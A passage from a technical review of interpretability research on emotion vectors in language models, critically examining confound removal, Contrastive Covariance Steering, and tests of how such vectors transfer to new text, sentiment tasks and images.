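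Cleaning the vectors slightly lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used all eight emotion scores to predict whether a text is positive or negative. Khan and colleagues found drops of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points across all four combinations of model and dataset. This is compatible with the large gain in AUROC, because each raw score contains the same unwanted quantity in a fixed proportion, and the classifier can learn weights that cancel it. Cleaning matters more to a researcher who uses only the fear vector, because she has no other scores with which to cancel that quantity.

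The small losses may be noise, but Khan and colleagues warn that the projection can also delete useful information. For example, if warmth is one of the main ways neutral conversations differ, the projection removes it from the vector for "loving", even though warmth is part of that emotion.

The method also fails to remove any confound that hardly varies in the neutral texts. Conversations about spreadsheets and recipes rarely take place at night, so their main components are unlikely to include darkness, and the fear vector would keep its 0.6 × *g*. Stories without emotion, some set at night and some during the day, would work better than neutral chats.

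Even cleaned vectors respond strongly to tokens with no emotional meaning of their own. Hollowell ran his vectors on 47,274 documents, and in at least 52% of them the highest score fell on such a token. When a document contained the emotion word, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A peak on a token like a comma or full stop does not always indicate a confound, because models can also store a summary of the preceding text there.

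### Comparing the target's scatter with its siblings'

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) start from the target's contrast with the category mean, *δ*ₜ, and use the variation within the category to decide which parts of that contrast to keep. They call this method Contrastive Covariance Steering.

The decision depends on scatter. For a class *c* and a direction of length one, the scatter is the average squared distance of the class's texts from the category mean, measured along that direction. A matrix *S*꜀ holds this information for all directions at once:

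*S*꜀ = *Σ*꜀ + *δ*꜀*δ*꜀ᵀ

The first term, the covariance matrix, describes how the texts vary around their class mean, and the second describes how far that mean lies from the category mean. A class can have high scatter along a direction because its texts differ from one another or because they all lie to one side of the category mean.

The next step is to subtract the siblings' average scatter from the target's:

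*A*ₜ = *S*ₜ − *r* × (average of the siblings' *S*꜀)

The number *r* sets how heavily the siblings' scatter counts. The method then looks for *k* directions at right angles to one another along which *A*ₜ is largest in total. These are the eigenvectors of *A*ₜ with the largest eigenvalues, which a computer can find in a single standard calculation, without any training. If they are *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the final vector is

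*v* = (*δ*ₜ · *w*₁)*w*₁ + … + (*δ*ₜ · *w*ₖ)*w*ₖ

This is also a projection, but it keeps at most 32 directions in the reported experiments and deletes the rest, whereas neutral-component removal deletes a few and keeps thousands.

### How it differs from Fisher's discriminant

Ronald Fisher proposed a related method in 1936. Fisher's discriminant is the direction that best separates classes relative to the variation within them. For one target against the rest, it is the difference between the means multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. If the entries of the activation vary independently, this is the same as dividing each entry of the difference by the within-class variance of the corresponding activation entry.

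The night example shows how the two methods compare. Suppose an activation has two independent entries, threat and darkness. Fear stories have 4 more threat than the stories of each sibling, and threat has a variance of 1 within every emotion. A night setting adds 5 to darkness. With 80% of the fear stories and 20% of the others at night, fear is 3 higher on darkness, and the variance within each emotion is 25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4. The plain contrast is then (4, 3). Here are the corrected directions for a category of four, with *k* = 1 and every result rescaled to a threat of 4:

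| Method | Threat | Darkness | Darkness as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contrast | 4 | 3 | 36% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, *r* = 1 | 4 | 3 | 36% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, *r* = 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 15% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, *r* = 10 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.1% |
| Fisher's discriminant | 4 | 0.75 | 3% |

At *r* = 1, the correction leaves the direction unchanged. Stories vary in darkness as much within fear as within the other emotions, so the two covariance matrices cancel along darkness. Only the displacements of the means remain, and these point along the original contrast. A larger *r* gives more weight to the other emotions' variation, which suppresses darkness. Fisher's discriminant also shrinks darkness, but without a parameter like *r* to choose.

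Fisher's discriminant also treats the target's own variation as noise, while Contrastive Covariance Steering favours directions along which the target varies. This preference makes sense if the fear stories range from unease to terror, but if they happened to cover more topics than the other stories, the method would favour topic directions too. Xenos and colleagues also point out that Fisher's approach finds one set of directions for all classes, while theirs finds a separate set for each target.

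Fisher's discriminant requires inverting a matrix with thousands of rows, and with only a few hundred texts, that matrix has no inverse unless the researcher adds a correction to it. Contrastive Covariance Steering avoids the inversion, but its scatter estimates also become unreliable with few texts. Xenos and colleagues don't compare their method with Fisher's discriminant, so it is unclear whether theirs works better in practice.

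Neither method can separate fear from darkness if every fear story takes place at night and no other story does, because the two always occur together in the data. The researcher needs some fear stories set during the day or some other stories set at night. Even then, she has to decide what counts as a confound. A racing heart, for example, could be a stylistic habit of the writer or part of what fear means.

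### The planted-topic test

Xenos and colleagues tested their method by deliberately adding a confound. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts range from fishing terms to punctuation marks. A language model rates each steered answer for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2.

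The researchers sorted the instructions into five topic clusters and built two training sets of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. They compared three methods: the plain contrast with the category mean, the corrected vector, and an "oracle" that uses the topic labels to delete the topic direction exactly.

| Vector | Score, natural topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed |
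|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contrast | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | – | 0.583 | 0 |

(The 0.62 follows from their statement that the corrected vector kept 88% of its score.)

A cosine of 0.849 means that topic made up 72% of the plain vector's squared length. The target's topics must have differed from those of the comparison classes, because the subtraction would have removed a skew common to all of them. The oracle's score shows that deleting one direction was enough to recover the concept, so the vector still contained it. The correction achieved most of the same improvement without topic labels.

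I think this is good evidence that the method can remove a large topic confound, but the test favours the method. Texts about most concepts vary in topic, so the siblings' scatter can reveal it. A habit found only in the target's texts would be much harder to detect. The night example also suggests that the result would depend on a fairly large *r* if only the target's topics were skewed.

The vectors for one unmanipulated concept, date-related programming, show what a confound can look like. Xenos and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's output layer to list the tokens that each vector promotes most. The top tokens for the standard difference-of-means vector were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those for the corrected vector were fragments of code for handling dates.

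### Centring, projection and the number of concepts

The standard difference of means subtracts the mean of a single reference class, which on AxBench is a set of texts without any of the concepts. Contrastive Covariance Steering instead subtracts the category mean from the target mean, then projects the result. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers applied the projection to both kinds of contrast in three models.

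Projection raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 when applied to differences from the single reference class, and by 0.17 to 0.19 when applied to differences from the category mean. Since the full method gained 0.36 to 0.47 over the standard difference of means, centring alone must have contributed roughly 0.17 to 0.30. The separate gains add up to more than the combined gain, so the two steps probably remove some of the same unwanted content.

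Another experiment varied the number of comparison concepts from 0 to 50, using 20 target concepts and five random draws for each number above zero. Most of the improvement came with the first 5 to 10 comparison concepts. The score was practically the same with 10 (0.811) as at its peak with 20 (0.814), and it declined at 50.

A researcher can't tell from these numbers how many siblings an emotion needs. Xenos and colleagues drew the comparison concepts at random from a pool of 470, so a concept about dogs might have Java output and European politics as its "siblings". Adding concepts also changed both the category mean and the scatter matrix, and the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

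The starting point of the sweep has a further disadvantage. With no added concepts, there are only two classes, the target and the concept-free set. Their means lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the category mean, so the matrix becomes

*A*ₜ = *Σ*ₜ − *r* × *Σ*₀ + (1 − *r*) × *δ*ₜ*δ*ₜᵀ

where *Σ*₀ is the covariance matrix of the concept-free set. At *r* = 1, the difference between the means has no influence on which directions the method keeps, and at higher values it counts against a direction. The researchers chose *r* separately for each concept from values between 0.3 and 100, so only the lowest setting gave any credit to the difference. Part of the gain from adding a few concepts may come from removing this handicap.

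### Benchmark results

The main comparison covers three models and four benchmarks: AxBench, seven emotions, the Big Five personality traits, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The tuned method beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, on a scale of 0 to 100 except for AxBench:

| Method | AxBench | Emotions | Personality | TruthfulQA |
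|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 23.2 | 60.7 | 79.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.03 | 76.7 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Standard difference of means | 0.48 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 84.8 |
| Best of the six other steering methods | 0.53 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, *k* = 32, *r* = 1 | 0.70 | 88.7 | 76.5 | 89.3 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, tuned | 0.84 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 92.2 |

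For emotions and personality, the score is the strongest expression a method reached while fluency and relevance stayed above 85. The tuned method had an advantage over the standard difference of means because the researchers could choose *k* and *r* for each concept as well as the steering strength, and they chose them using the evaluation prompts. The version with fixed settings is therefore a fairer comparison, and it still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. On AxBench, a simple instruction in the prompt beat every steering method.

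The emotion results are the most relevant here because these siblings belong to one category, but the benchmark doesn't include the plain one-versus-rest contrast. The improvement from 78.9 to 89.4 comes from centring and projection together, and the experiment that separates their effects covers only AxBench.

The tuned values of *r* suggest that penalising the siblings' scatter is less useful for emotions than for AxBench concepts. On Llama, tuning selected an *r* of 3 or more for 38 of the 50 AxBench concepts. For emotions, it selected 0.3 or less in 11 of 21 combinations of emotion and model. In five of those 11, *r* was zero, which removes the siblings from the choice of directions. On every model, *r* was at most 0.3 for contempt and disgust and at least 10 for happiness.

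One explanation is that most of the seven emotions are unpleasant. A strong penalty would then remove unpleasantness from the vectors for contempt and disgust, because their siblings share it. Happiness would not have this problem because it is pleasant. When siblings are closely related to the target, the scatter that reveals a confound can also represent part of the target.

Human ratings support the ranking of the methods on AxBench. Twenty-three people rated 296 answers without knowing which method produced them, and the corrected vectors won 58% to 67% of the comparisons with each alternative. Most answers had only one rater, though. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the corrected vectors, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the standard difference of means.

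Four of the paper's five authors list the company Tavus as an affiliation. They promise to release their code and data once the paper is accepted, which would let others check the results and add the missing comparison for emotions.

### Removing the scenario from paired replies

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, have a model answer each scenario once in a neutral tone and once with a given emotion. Their method, EmoVec, then subtracts the neutral activation from the emotional one. As with crossed topics, this cancels only what the scenario contributes equally to both replies. Each of the eight emotions also has its own scenarios, so anger may still be paired with arguments about money more often than joy is.

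To remove this remaining content, EmoVec centres the differences for each emotion by subtracting their average, deletes the main directions of variation among all the centred differences, and uses the main remaining direction for each emotion as its vector. But the average difference is the usual emotion vector, because it captures what the replies expressing that emotion have in common. Subtracting it leaves only how those replies differ from one another. The final direction might still reflect emotion if some replies are more intense than others, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

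The researchers may not have used the formulas they published. They describe a plot in which the cleaned differences form well-separated clusters by emotion, which should be impossible if the average for every emotion is zero, as the formulas imply. Subtracting the average over all emotions instead would produce such clusters, and it would also make the first step a one-versus-rest contrast.

Steering with the vectors made the replies more emotional. GPT-4o's average rating of emotional expression in Qwen2.5-7B's replies rose from 69.5 to 84.2 out of 100 at the highest steering strength. But Yong and colleagues give no results for vectors without the cleaning steps, although they say in the abstract that ablations confirm the value of these steps. The experiments therefore can't show whether removing the scenario content helped, or how EmoVec's cleaning compares with Contrastive Covariance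 Steering.

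## Whether the vectors read text outside the set

A confound goes unnoticed when the test texts share it. If most of the fear stories take place at night, the fear vector will also do well on new night-time stories by the same writer. To find out whether the vector represents fear, the researcher has to test it on different material. For vectors made from stories about fear, anger, sadness and joy, this could be a new kind of text about a listed emotion, such as a frightened customer's email, or a passage about an unlisted emotion, such as disgust. It could also be a text about no emotion, such as a tax form, or another medium, such as a photograph of a frightened face.

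A fear vector could rank emails correctly and still give the tax form a high score, so success on one kind of material doesn't carry over to the next. Most studies cover one or two kinds:

| Study | Material | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public documents and chats | New texts, judged by their highest-scoring passages |
| Anthropic | Prompts that imply an emotion | New texts about listed emotions |
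| Hollowell | Public documents and chats | New texts, and text about no emotion |
| Khan and colleagues | Reddit comments and conversations | New texts about listed emotions |
| Khan and colleagues | Tweets and reviews, labelled positive or negative | New texts and a new task |
| Xing and colleagues | Photographs of faces, some neutral or contemptuous | New examples, no emotion, an unlisted emotion |
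| Xing and colleagues | Story vectors against image vectors | Another medium, with one emotion left out of the mapping |

### Emotions that a text implies without naming

Anthropic ran its vectors over public documents and chat logs and looked at the highest-scoring passages. The excerpts it printed fit their emotions, so the vectors work on more than Claude's own stories. But the top passages in a large corpus are the easiest cases, and they don't show how many fearful passages score low or how many ordinary ones score fairly high. In Gemma, even the top passages were uneven. Hollowell reports that most of those for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and that a patent for a combustion engine appeared among them for both emotions.

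A more controlled test used twelve prompts, each suggesting a different emotion without naming it. In the prompt for "desperate", the user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. (Eviction is also one of the story topics, but the stories for every emotion use the same topics.) Anthropic recorded the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and computed its cosine with each vector. The matching vector's cosine generally stood out from the others.

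The "loving" vector also rose on all twelve prompts, including one about a break-in. Anthropic attributes this to the model tending to answer with sympathy. A separate test supports that explanation. On eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The twelve-prompt test therefore measures the tone of the coming reply as well as the emotion in the prompt.

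Hollowell tried the twelve prompts on Gemma, taking the activation from the last token of the user's message. The matching vector did not rank first for any of them. Each vector had its own large offset, so he subtracted each vector's average score over the twelve prompts. The right emotion then ranked in the top 15 for all twelve, whereas random guessing among the 171 emotions would achieve this for about one. But he introduced this scoring after the strict test had failed, and ranking in the top 15 is much easier than ranking first. He treats the result only as a clue.

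The offset is something to expect whenever vectors move to a new kind of text. If *x̄* is the average activation over the new texts, the score of a text *x* on a vector *v* is

*x* · *v* = (*x* − *x̄*) · *v* + *x̄* · *v*

The last term is an offset that is the same for every text but differs between vectors. Suppose chat prompts score 5 on joy and 1 on fear on average. A prompt about a burglary that adds 3 to the fear score and leaves joy unchanged still scores higher on joy. Subtracting the category mean from the stories doesn't prevent this, because chats have a different background from stories. The offset doesn't affect which prompt scores highest on fear, so a test that ranks texts on one vector at a time, such as AUROC, can't detect it. Finding which emotion dominates a text requires resetting the zero point using texts of the new kind.

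To check whether the vectors respond to more than vocabulary, Anthropic wrote prompts that differ only in a number. In one, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion scores change as the dose goes from safe to dangerous. In another, a cheerful user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, says the pain is all gone and asks for help getting more. The differing digit has no clear effect on the "terrified" score in the early layers. In later layers, the score is higher for the larger dose, most clearly at the colon before the reply.

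The two prompts differ by one digit, so a vector for frightened vocabulary couldn't produce this result. But nobody in the prompt is frightened, and the user feels great. Anthropic interprets the rise as the model's assessment of the situation. Similarly, a chemical plant's safety manual scored nearly the same on the invented fear vector as a fear story. A vector that rises with danger would help detect dangerous situations, but would cause false alarms if used to detect frightened people.

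### A classifier that worked only on its own dialogues

The story vectors represent whichever emotion matters at the current point in a text. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also represents a character's emotion at every token, even when the conversation is about something else. The researchers generated dialogues for fifteen emotions, each opening with a description of a character's emotional state. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which learns a set of weights for each emotion, to predict the emotion from the activations during that character's turns.

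| What the character does with the emotion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses it naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story | 0.760 |
| Discusses other people | 0.826 |

These figures come from the held-out 10% of the data, and guessing would score 0.067. On natural documents, however, the classifier's directions produced very weak activations, and the passages that scored highest contained little recognisable emotion.

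One possible reason is the training set. The held-out dialogues come from the same generator as the rest, so they share its patterns. If every character who hides anger gives clipped answers about being fine, a classifier can learn the clipped answers. A constant record of the emotion shouldn't depend on the topic, but accuracy drops by about half when the topic is neutral and the character's words reveal little about the emotion, which supports this explanation. Much of the success in the other conditions probably came from the content of the dialogues. The 0.386 accuracy with neutral topics is well above chance, but it may come from the opening description, which natural documents don't have. Later tokens can access that description through attention if it stays in the context.

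The classifier's training set had no neutral text, so it learned only to tell fifteen emotions apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because the story vectors have the same limitation and still find emotional passages. The dialogue format can't be the whole explanation either, since Anthropic got similar results from emotion vectors built on dialogues and on stories.

The training method could also matter. Subtracting averages gives most weight to the directions along which the emotions differ most, while logistic regression favors the most reliable difference, even if it is tiny. Suppose two emotions differ by 4 in one entry of the activation, with a standard deviation of 4 within each emotion, and by 0.4 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means is (4, 0.4) and depends mostly on the first entry. A classifier with enough data and no penalty on large weights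 would give the second entry 160 times the weight of the first, because the emotions hardly overlap there. If natural text also varies by only about 0.1 along that entry, the classifier's scores on it will be very small. The weak activations might therefore be due more to the use of logistic regression than to anything about emotion.

The third possibility is that the model keeps no constant record. Anthropic suspects that the classifier overfitted to its training data. It suggests that any such record would be nonlinear or held in the stored vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens, so that the model can retrieve the emotion when needed.

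Of the three explanations, the training set has the most direct support, because of the drop on neutral topics. The failure on natural text is only weak evidence that no record exists, since a classifier that had learned patterns specific to the dialogues would fail there whether or not one exists. Computing difference-of-means vectors from the same five kinds of dialogue would test whether the method was at fault, and training a classifier on the stories would test whether logistic regression can work on natural documents at all. The result is a reason for caution about any study that reports only how well its vectors separate siblings in held-out data from the same source.

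### Scores on ordinary documents

Hollowell tested whether the cosines between Gemma's emotion vectors predict how their scores correlate on natural text. For each of the 14,535 pairs of vectors, he correlated their scores across 831,703 tokens and compared the result with their cosine. The correlations and cosines agreed closely (r = 0.907), and almost as closely after he removed differences between documents (0.895) or left out the tokens with extreme scores (0.894). He concludes that the vectors' behaviour on natural text reflects their geometry.

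Part of this agreement is arithmetic. If *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores on two vectors *v* and *w* is

*v*ᵀ*Σw* / √(*v*ᵀ*Σv* × *w*ᵀ*Σw*)

If activations vary equally in all directions, this expression equals the cosine between *v* and *w*, whatever the text, and for random vectors as well as emotion vectors. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are nearly identical, so their scores will rise and fall together on almost any text. The result does show that no single direction dominates the others, as one did in the uncleaned Qwen vectors. But it is weak evidence about emotion without a comparison on text that contains no emotion. If the agreement were also about 0.9 on computer code, it would follow mostly from the geometry of the vectors. The tokens also came from only 723 documents, chosen because they gave the highest scores on at least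 one vector.

Individual tokens are a poor guide to what a vector represents. For 52.6% of the vectors, the highest-scoring token had no emotional meaning of its own. Numbers were the most common of these tokens, because one of the chat collections replaces names with codes such as "NAME_1" and many vectors scored highest on the digit. The true share of misleading tokens is probably higher, since Hollowell didn't judge whether the remaining words fit their emotions. But random directions also scored highest on tokens without emotional meaning 66.0% of the time, so much of the problem comes from looking at extreme scores.

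The top scores also fail to separate closely related emotions. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document. Hollowell collected the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear words and found only 72 distinct peaks among the 320 passages. He writes that the fear family acts as a single detector for a racing heart at this extreme. Differences between "afraid" and "terrified" that are measurable in the stories may therefore do little to help find examples in real documents.

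His other test compares each emotion's own stories with ordinary text. All 171 vectors gave their own stories a higher average score than natural text. The gap ranged from 1.01 to 3.86 standard deviations of the natural-text scores, with a median of 2.08. Some separation was inevitable. For emotion *k*, the gap before any rescaling is

*d*ₖ · (*m*ₖ − *N*)

where *d*ₖ is the vector, *m*ₖ the average activation over its stories and *N* the average over natural text. Because the vectors sum to zero, *N* cancels when we add up all the gaps, and the total equals the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. The gaps therefore have to be positive on average, whatever the natural text is about. What the arithmetic doesn't guarantee is that every one of them is positive, or that they are this large.

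The size of the gap matters most for a monitor. The vectors for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" have gaps below 1.2 standard deviations. If scores on natural text follow a bell curve, more than 11% of those scores would exceed the average for stories about the emotion. At the median gap, the share would be about 2%, which is still 20,000 false alarms per million scores if hardly any of the text is about the emotion. Hollowell suggests that generic distress is common in ordinary text. That would explain the small gaps and mean that some of the high scores are correct, but counting those would require labels for the natural documents.

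### From emotions to positive and negative

Khan and colleagues derived their vectors from natural text and tested them on labeled text. On 712 held-out Reddit comments, the cleaned vectors reached an average AUROC of 0.876 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.896 in the larger one. They also scored 490 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, a different source with the same emotions. However, they used both sets to choose the layer, so neither is an independent test of the finished vectors. Each comparison is between one emotion and six others, so the figures don't cover text without emotion.

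They also tested whether the emotion vectors help predict a text's sentiment, positive or negative. They computed eight emotion scores for each text and trained a classifier on them. For comparison, they trained classifiers on seven random directions and on the full activation.

| Accuracy (%) | Tweets, smaller model | Tweets, larger model | Film reviews, smaller model | Film reviews, larger model |
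|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 53.11 | 54.22 | 63.08 | 62.00 |
| Emotion scores | 88.66 | 90.70 | 81.88 | 79.13 |
| Full activation | 91.70 | 93.46 | 89.11 | 91.28 |

The tweets come from the TweetEval benchmark and the film reviews from SST-2. On tweets, a classifier using only the eight emotion scores does nearly as well as one using the full activation. On the reviews, which are further from Reddit comments in style, it falls 7 to 12 points short. In both cases, the classifier learned its weights from thousands of labelled tweets or reviews, so the results show that the vectors transfer but don't test whether the rule for combining their scores does.

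The vectors' geometry largely explains the success. Four of the eight emotions are pleasant and four are unpleasant, so telling them apart already requires information about valence. Khan and colleagues also computed a sentiment direction, the average activation for positive texts minus the average for negative ones. The seven-dimensional space spanned by the emotion vectors contained 57% to 59% of this direction's squared length for tweets and 41% to 50% for film reviews. A random space of the same dimension would contain less than 1%.

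To test whether the models themselves use these directions when asked for a text's sentiment, the researchers deleted the emotion space from the activations while the models answered. Accuracy on 600 tweets fell from 87.17% to 77.83% in the smaller model and from 87.50% to 77.83% in the larger one. Deleting random spaces of the same size lowered accuracy by less than one point.

That comparison is unfair, because activations have a much larger component in the emotion space than in a random one. Deleting the emotion space changed the activation by 4.66% of its squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger one, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for a random space. The researchers therefore deleted only part of the emotion component, choosing the fraction for each text so that both deletions changed the activation by the same amount. The squared change grows with the square of the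 fraction deleted, so they removed roughly 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one.

| Extra accuracy lost, compared with random deletion | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |
| Film reviews | 0.66 points | 0.57 points |

On 600 texts, 2.39 points is about 14 tweets and 0.57 points is three or four reviews. The losses on tweets remain statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons, though only barely in the larger model (p = 0.042, and 0.048 for the cleaned vectors). Stricter confidence intervals for that model include zero. None of the losses on reviews is significant after the correction. The intervals for reviews are wide enough to allow a small real effect, so the difference between the two datasets is uncertain. Khan and colleagues call both experiments exploratory, partly because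 they had already examined the tweets in earlier work.

Even the result on tweets doesn't establish that the model uses emotions to judge sentiment. The deleted emotion space contains more than half of the sentiment direction, so deleting any other space that contains as much of it might do the same damage. A better control would match the emotion space in its overlap with sentiment as well as in the size of the change. Khan and colleagues accept that the effect may not be specific to emotion.

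The last experiment measures practical value. The model's own answer gives a margin, the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". The researchers trained one classifier on the margin alone and another on the margin plus the eight emotion scores. They then applied both, without retraining, to 20,000 Amazon reviews. The table shows how many points the emotion scores added to the accuracy of the margin alone:

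| Training texts | Model | Gain on the same kind of text | Gain on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Smaller | +6.26 | +0.52 |
| Tweets | Larger | +1.55 | −0.30 |
| Film reviews | Smaller | +1.04 | +1.58 |
| Film reviews | Larger | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Most of the large gain on tweets disappears on Amazon reviews, and in the larger model it becomes a small loss. The emotion scores still improved on the uncorrected model in all four settings, by 0.52 to 1.77 points. But a classifier given only the margin can do little more than move the cut-off between "positive" and "negative", and in the larger model that accounts for the whole improvement. On Amazon, the emotion scores helped beyond that only in the smaller model, whose own answers left more room for correction.

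### Faces with no emotion, and with an unlisted one

Xing and colleagues built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three vision-language models, using three sets of generated stories and four sets of images. Two of the image sets, AffectNet and RAF-DB, contain photographs of real faces. The other two contain synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes.

The photo collections include classes outside the six, which allows a test that the text studies lack. For each vector made from AffectNet, the researchers ranked 3,999 new photographs by their cosine with it and examined the top 50. The disgust vector mostly retrieved disgusted faces (80%, 66% and 68% in the three models), and most of its mistakes were angry faces. About an eighth of the photographs show neutral faces and another eighth show contempt, an emotion with no vector of its own. The published breakdown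 rules out any contemptuous faces in the top 50 for disgust or fear in any model, and it lists no neutral ones. Contempt is close to disgust in meaning, so its absence is an encouraging sign that the vectors can exclude an unlisted emotion, but the result covers only two vectors and the very top of the ranking.

The same procedure failed for disgust on RAF-DB. Only 8%, 16% and 6% of the top 50 faces were disgusted, compared with 5% expected by chance. Happy faces made up 32% to 46%, close to their 39% share of the collection. Neutral faces made up 34% to 48%, well above their share of about 22%, so the vector mainly selected for faces with no emotion.

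Even so, the RAF-DB vectors can separate disgust from the other five emotions. When the researchers centred the activations and assigned each emotional face to the vector with the highest score, they identified 48% to 60% of the disgusted faces correctly, compared with 17% by chance. This works because a happy face that scores fairly high on disgust can score even higher on happiness. A neutral face has no vector of its own that could score highest, and the classification test left neutral faces out. The researchers had removed the main directions of variation among neutral faces from the vectors, but that doesn't move the average neutral face to zero.

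The choice of photographs also changed which emotions resembled each other. Disgust lies closer to anger with AffectNet and to happiness with RAF-DB, while fear lies closer to surprise with AffectNet and to anger with RAF-DB. To compare sources, Xing and colleagues ranked the 15 pairs of emotions by distance and correlated the rankings. Different models given the same material had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.66 for the same model given different material. Between RAF-DB and the other sources, it was 0.04. A vector's neighbours therefore depend more on the examples than on which of these three models is used. Classification transferred better than the neighbours did, with vectors from RAF-DB assigning 38% to 42% of AffectNet faces to the right one of six emotions.

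### From stories to pictures

Within a model, the story vector and the image vector for the same emotion have an average cosine of 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the sources. This is far above chance, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But it is well below the 0.60 to 0.71 between vectors from two different sets of stories. Even at a cosine of 0.31, less than 10% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

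The two sets of vectors could still have the same shape but different orientations. To test this, Xing and colleagues found the rotation (reflections allowed) that best mapped five of the story vectors onto the corresponding image vectors. They applied it to the sixth story vector and measured its cosine with the sixth image vector, repeating this with each emotion left out in turn. Fitting on all six would not have been a useful test, because even random directions in place of the image vectors then gave an average cosine of 0.86. With one emotion left out, the random directions gave a cosine of zero.

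| Image source | Cosine before rotation | Left-out emotion after rotation | Comparisons above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 0.16–0.27 | 0.29–0.43 | 9 of 9 |
| Synthetic portraits | 0.22–0.31 | 0.33–0.53 | 9 of 9 |
| Synthetic scenes | 0.19–0.28 | 0.29–0.36 | 9 of 9 |
| RAF-DB | 0.15–0.26 | 0.08–0.21 | 4 of 9 |

The threshold is two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. For RAF-DB, the rotation lowered the cosine for the left-out emotion in eight of the nine comparisons. This is consistent with RAF-DB's unusual pattern of neighbouring emotions. If disgust is near happiness in one set and near anger in the other, a rotation fitted to the other five emotions can't place disgust correctly.

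### Whether the left-out emotion was really left out

This test may be flawed because the researchers subtracted the mean over all six emotions before leaving one out. The six raw vectors therefore sum to zero, so the sixth is minus the sum of the other five, for stories and images alike. A rotation that turned the first five story vectors exactly into their image counterparts would automatically predict the sixth perfectly. If all six emotions were equally far apart, this would work even with scrambled labels.

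Xing and colleagues take a step that largely prevents this. Before fitting the rotation, they centre the five remaining vectors again, separately for stories and images. If *m*ₖ is the class mean for emotion *k*, *M* the mean over all six and *m̄* the mean over the five, the centred vector is

(*m*ₖ − *M*) − (*m̄* − *M*) = *m*ₖ − *m̄*

*M* cancels, which removes the sixth emotion, so the fit now depends only on how the other five differ from one another. The left-out vector, *m*₆ − *M*, equals 5/6 of *m*₆ − *m̄*, so this is a fair test of whether the sixth emotion lies in the corresponding direction from the other five in both media.

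A little of the problem remains, because the researchers scaled the vectors to length one before this step. If the original lengths differ, *M* no longer cancels exactly and some information about the sixth emotion gets into the fit. The shuffled labels provide a check, because the shuffled sets contain the same six vectors with the same sum, so any advantage from the sum should also raise their scores. Xing and colleagues reassigned the labels on one side 500 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. The real labels still scored 2.6 to 4.6 standard deviations higher for the three image sources other than RAF-DB. The random directions are a weaker check, since they sum to zero only if centred.

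Some of the advantage over shuffled labels may come from the similarity between story and image vectors that existed before the rotation (cosines of 0.16 to 0.31), and this possibility is harder to rule out within one model. Five vectors determine only a small part of a rotation in 4,096 dimensions. For the rest, the researchers chose the solution closest to no rotation, so the sixth story vector keeps some of its original similarity to the sixth image vector. Shuffling the labels destroys this similarity as well.

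Comparisons between models avoid this, because vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL start with cosines near zero. After a rotation fitted on five emotions, the two models' vectors for the sixth had an average cosine of 0.13 to 0.45, depending on the source, and all seven sources exceeded the threshold. Both vectors in each pair come from the same stories or pictures, so they test transfer between models, not between media.

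In a stricter version, the researchers fitted the rotation without any emotion vectors, so the fact that those vectors sum to zero can't have helped. They showed both models the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs and matched the resulting activations. This rotation raised the average cosine between the two models' AffectNet vectors from near zero to 0.47, and one fitted on neutral faces raised it to 0.70.

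All of these tests leave an emotion out of the mapping, but the sixth vector on each side still comes from labelled examples of that emotion. Xing and colleagues also note that their test concerns the relations among six existing vectors and doesn't produce a vector for an emotion without examples. A full test of whether the mapping can produce one would involve building story vectors for all six emotions but image vectors for only five, using the rotation to predict the sixth image vector, and checking whether the predicted vector identifies the right faces.

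## What happens when the vectors are used for steering

Steering with a one-versus-rest vector for fear adds the average fear activation and subtracts the average over anger, sadness and joy. If the output becomes more fearful, the cause could be the added fear, the subtracted emotions, or both.

### Towards the target and away from its siblings

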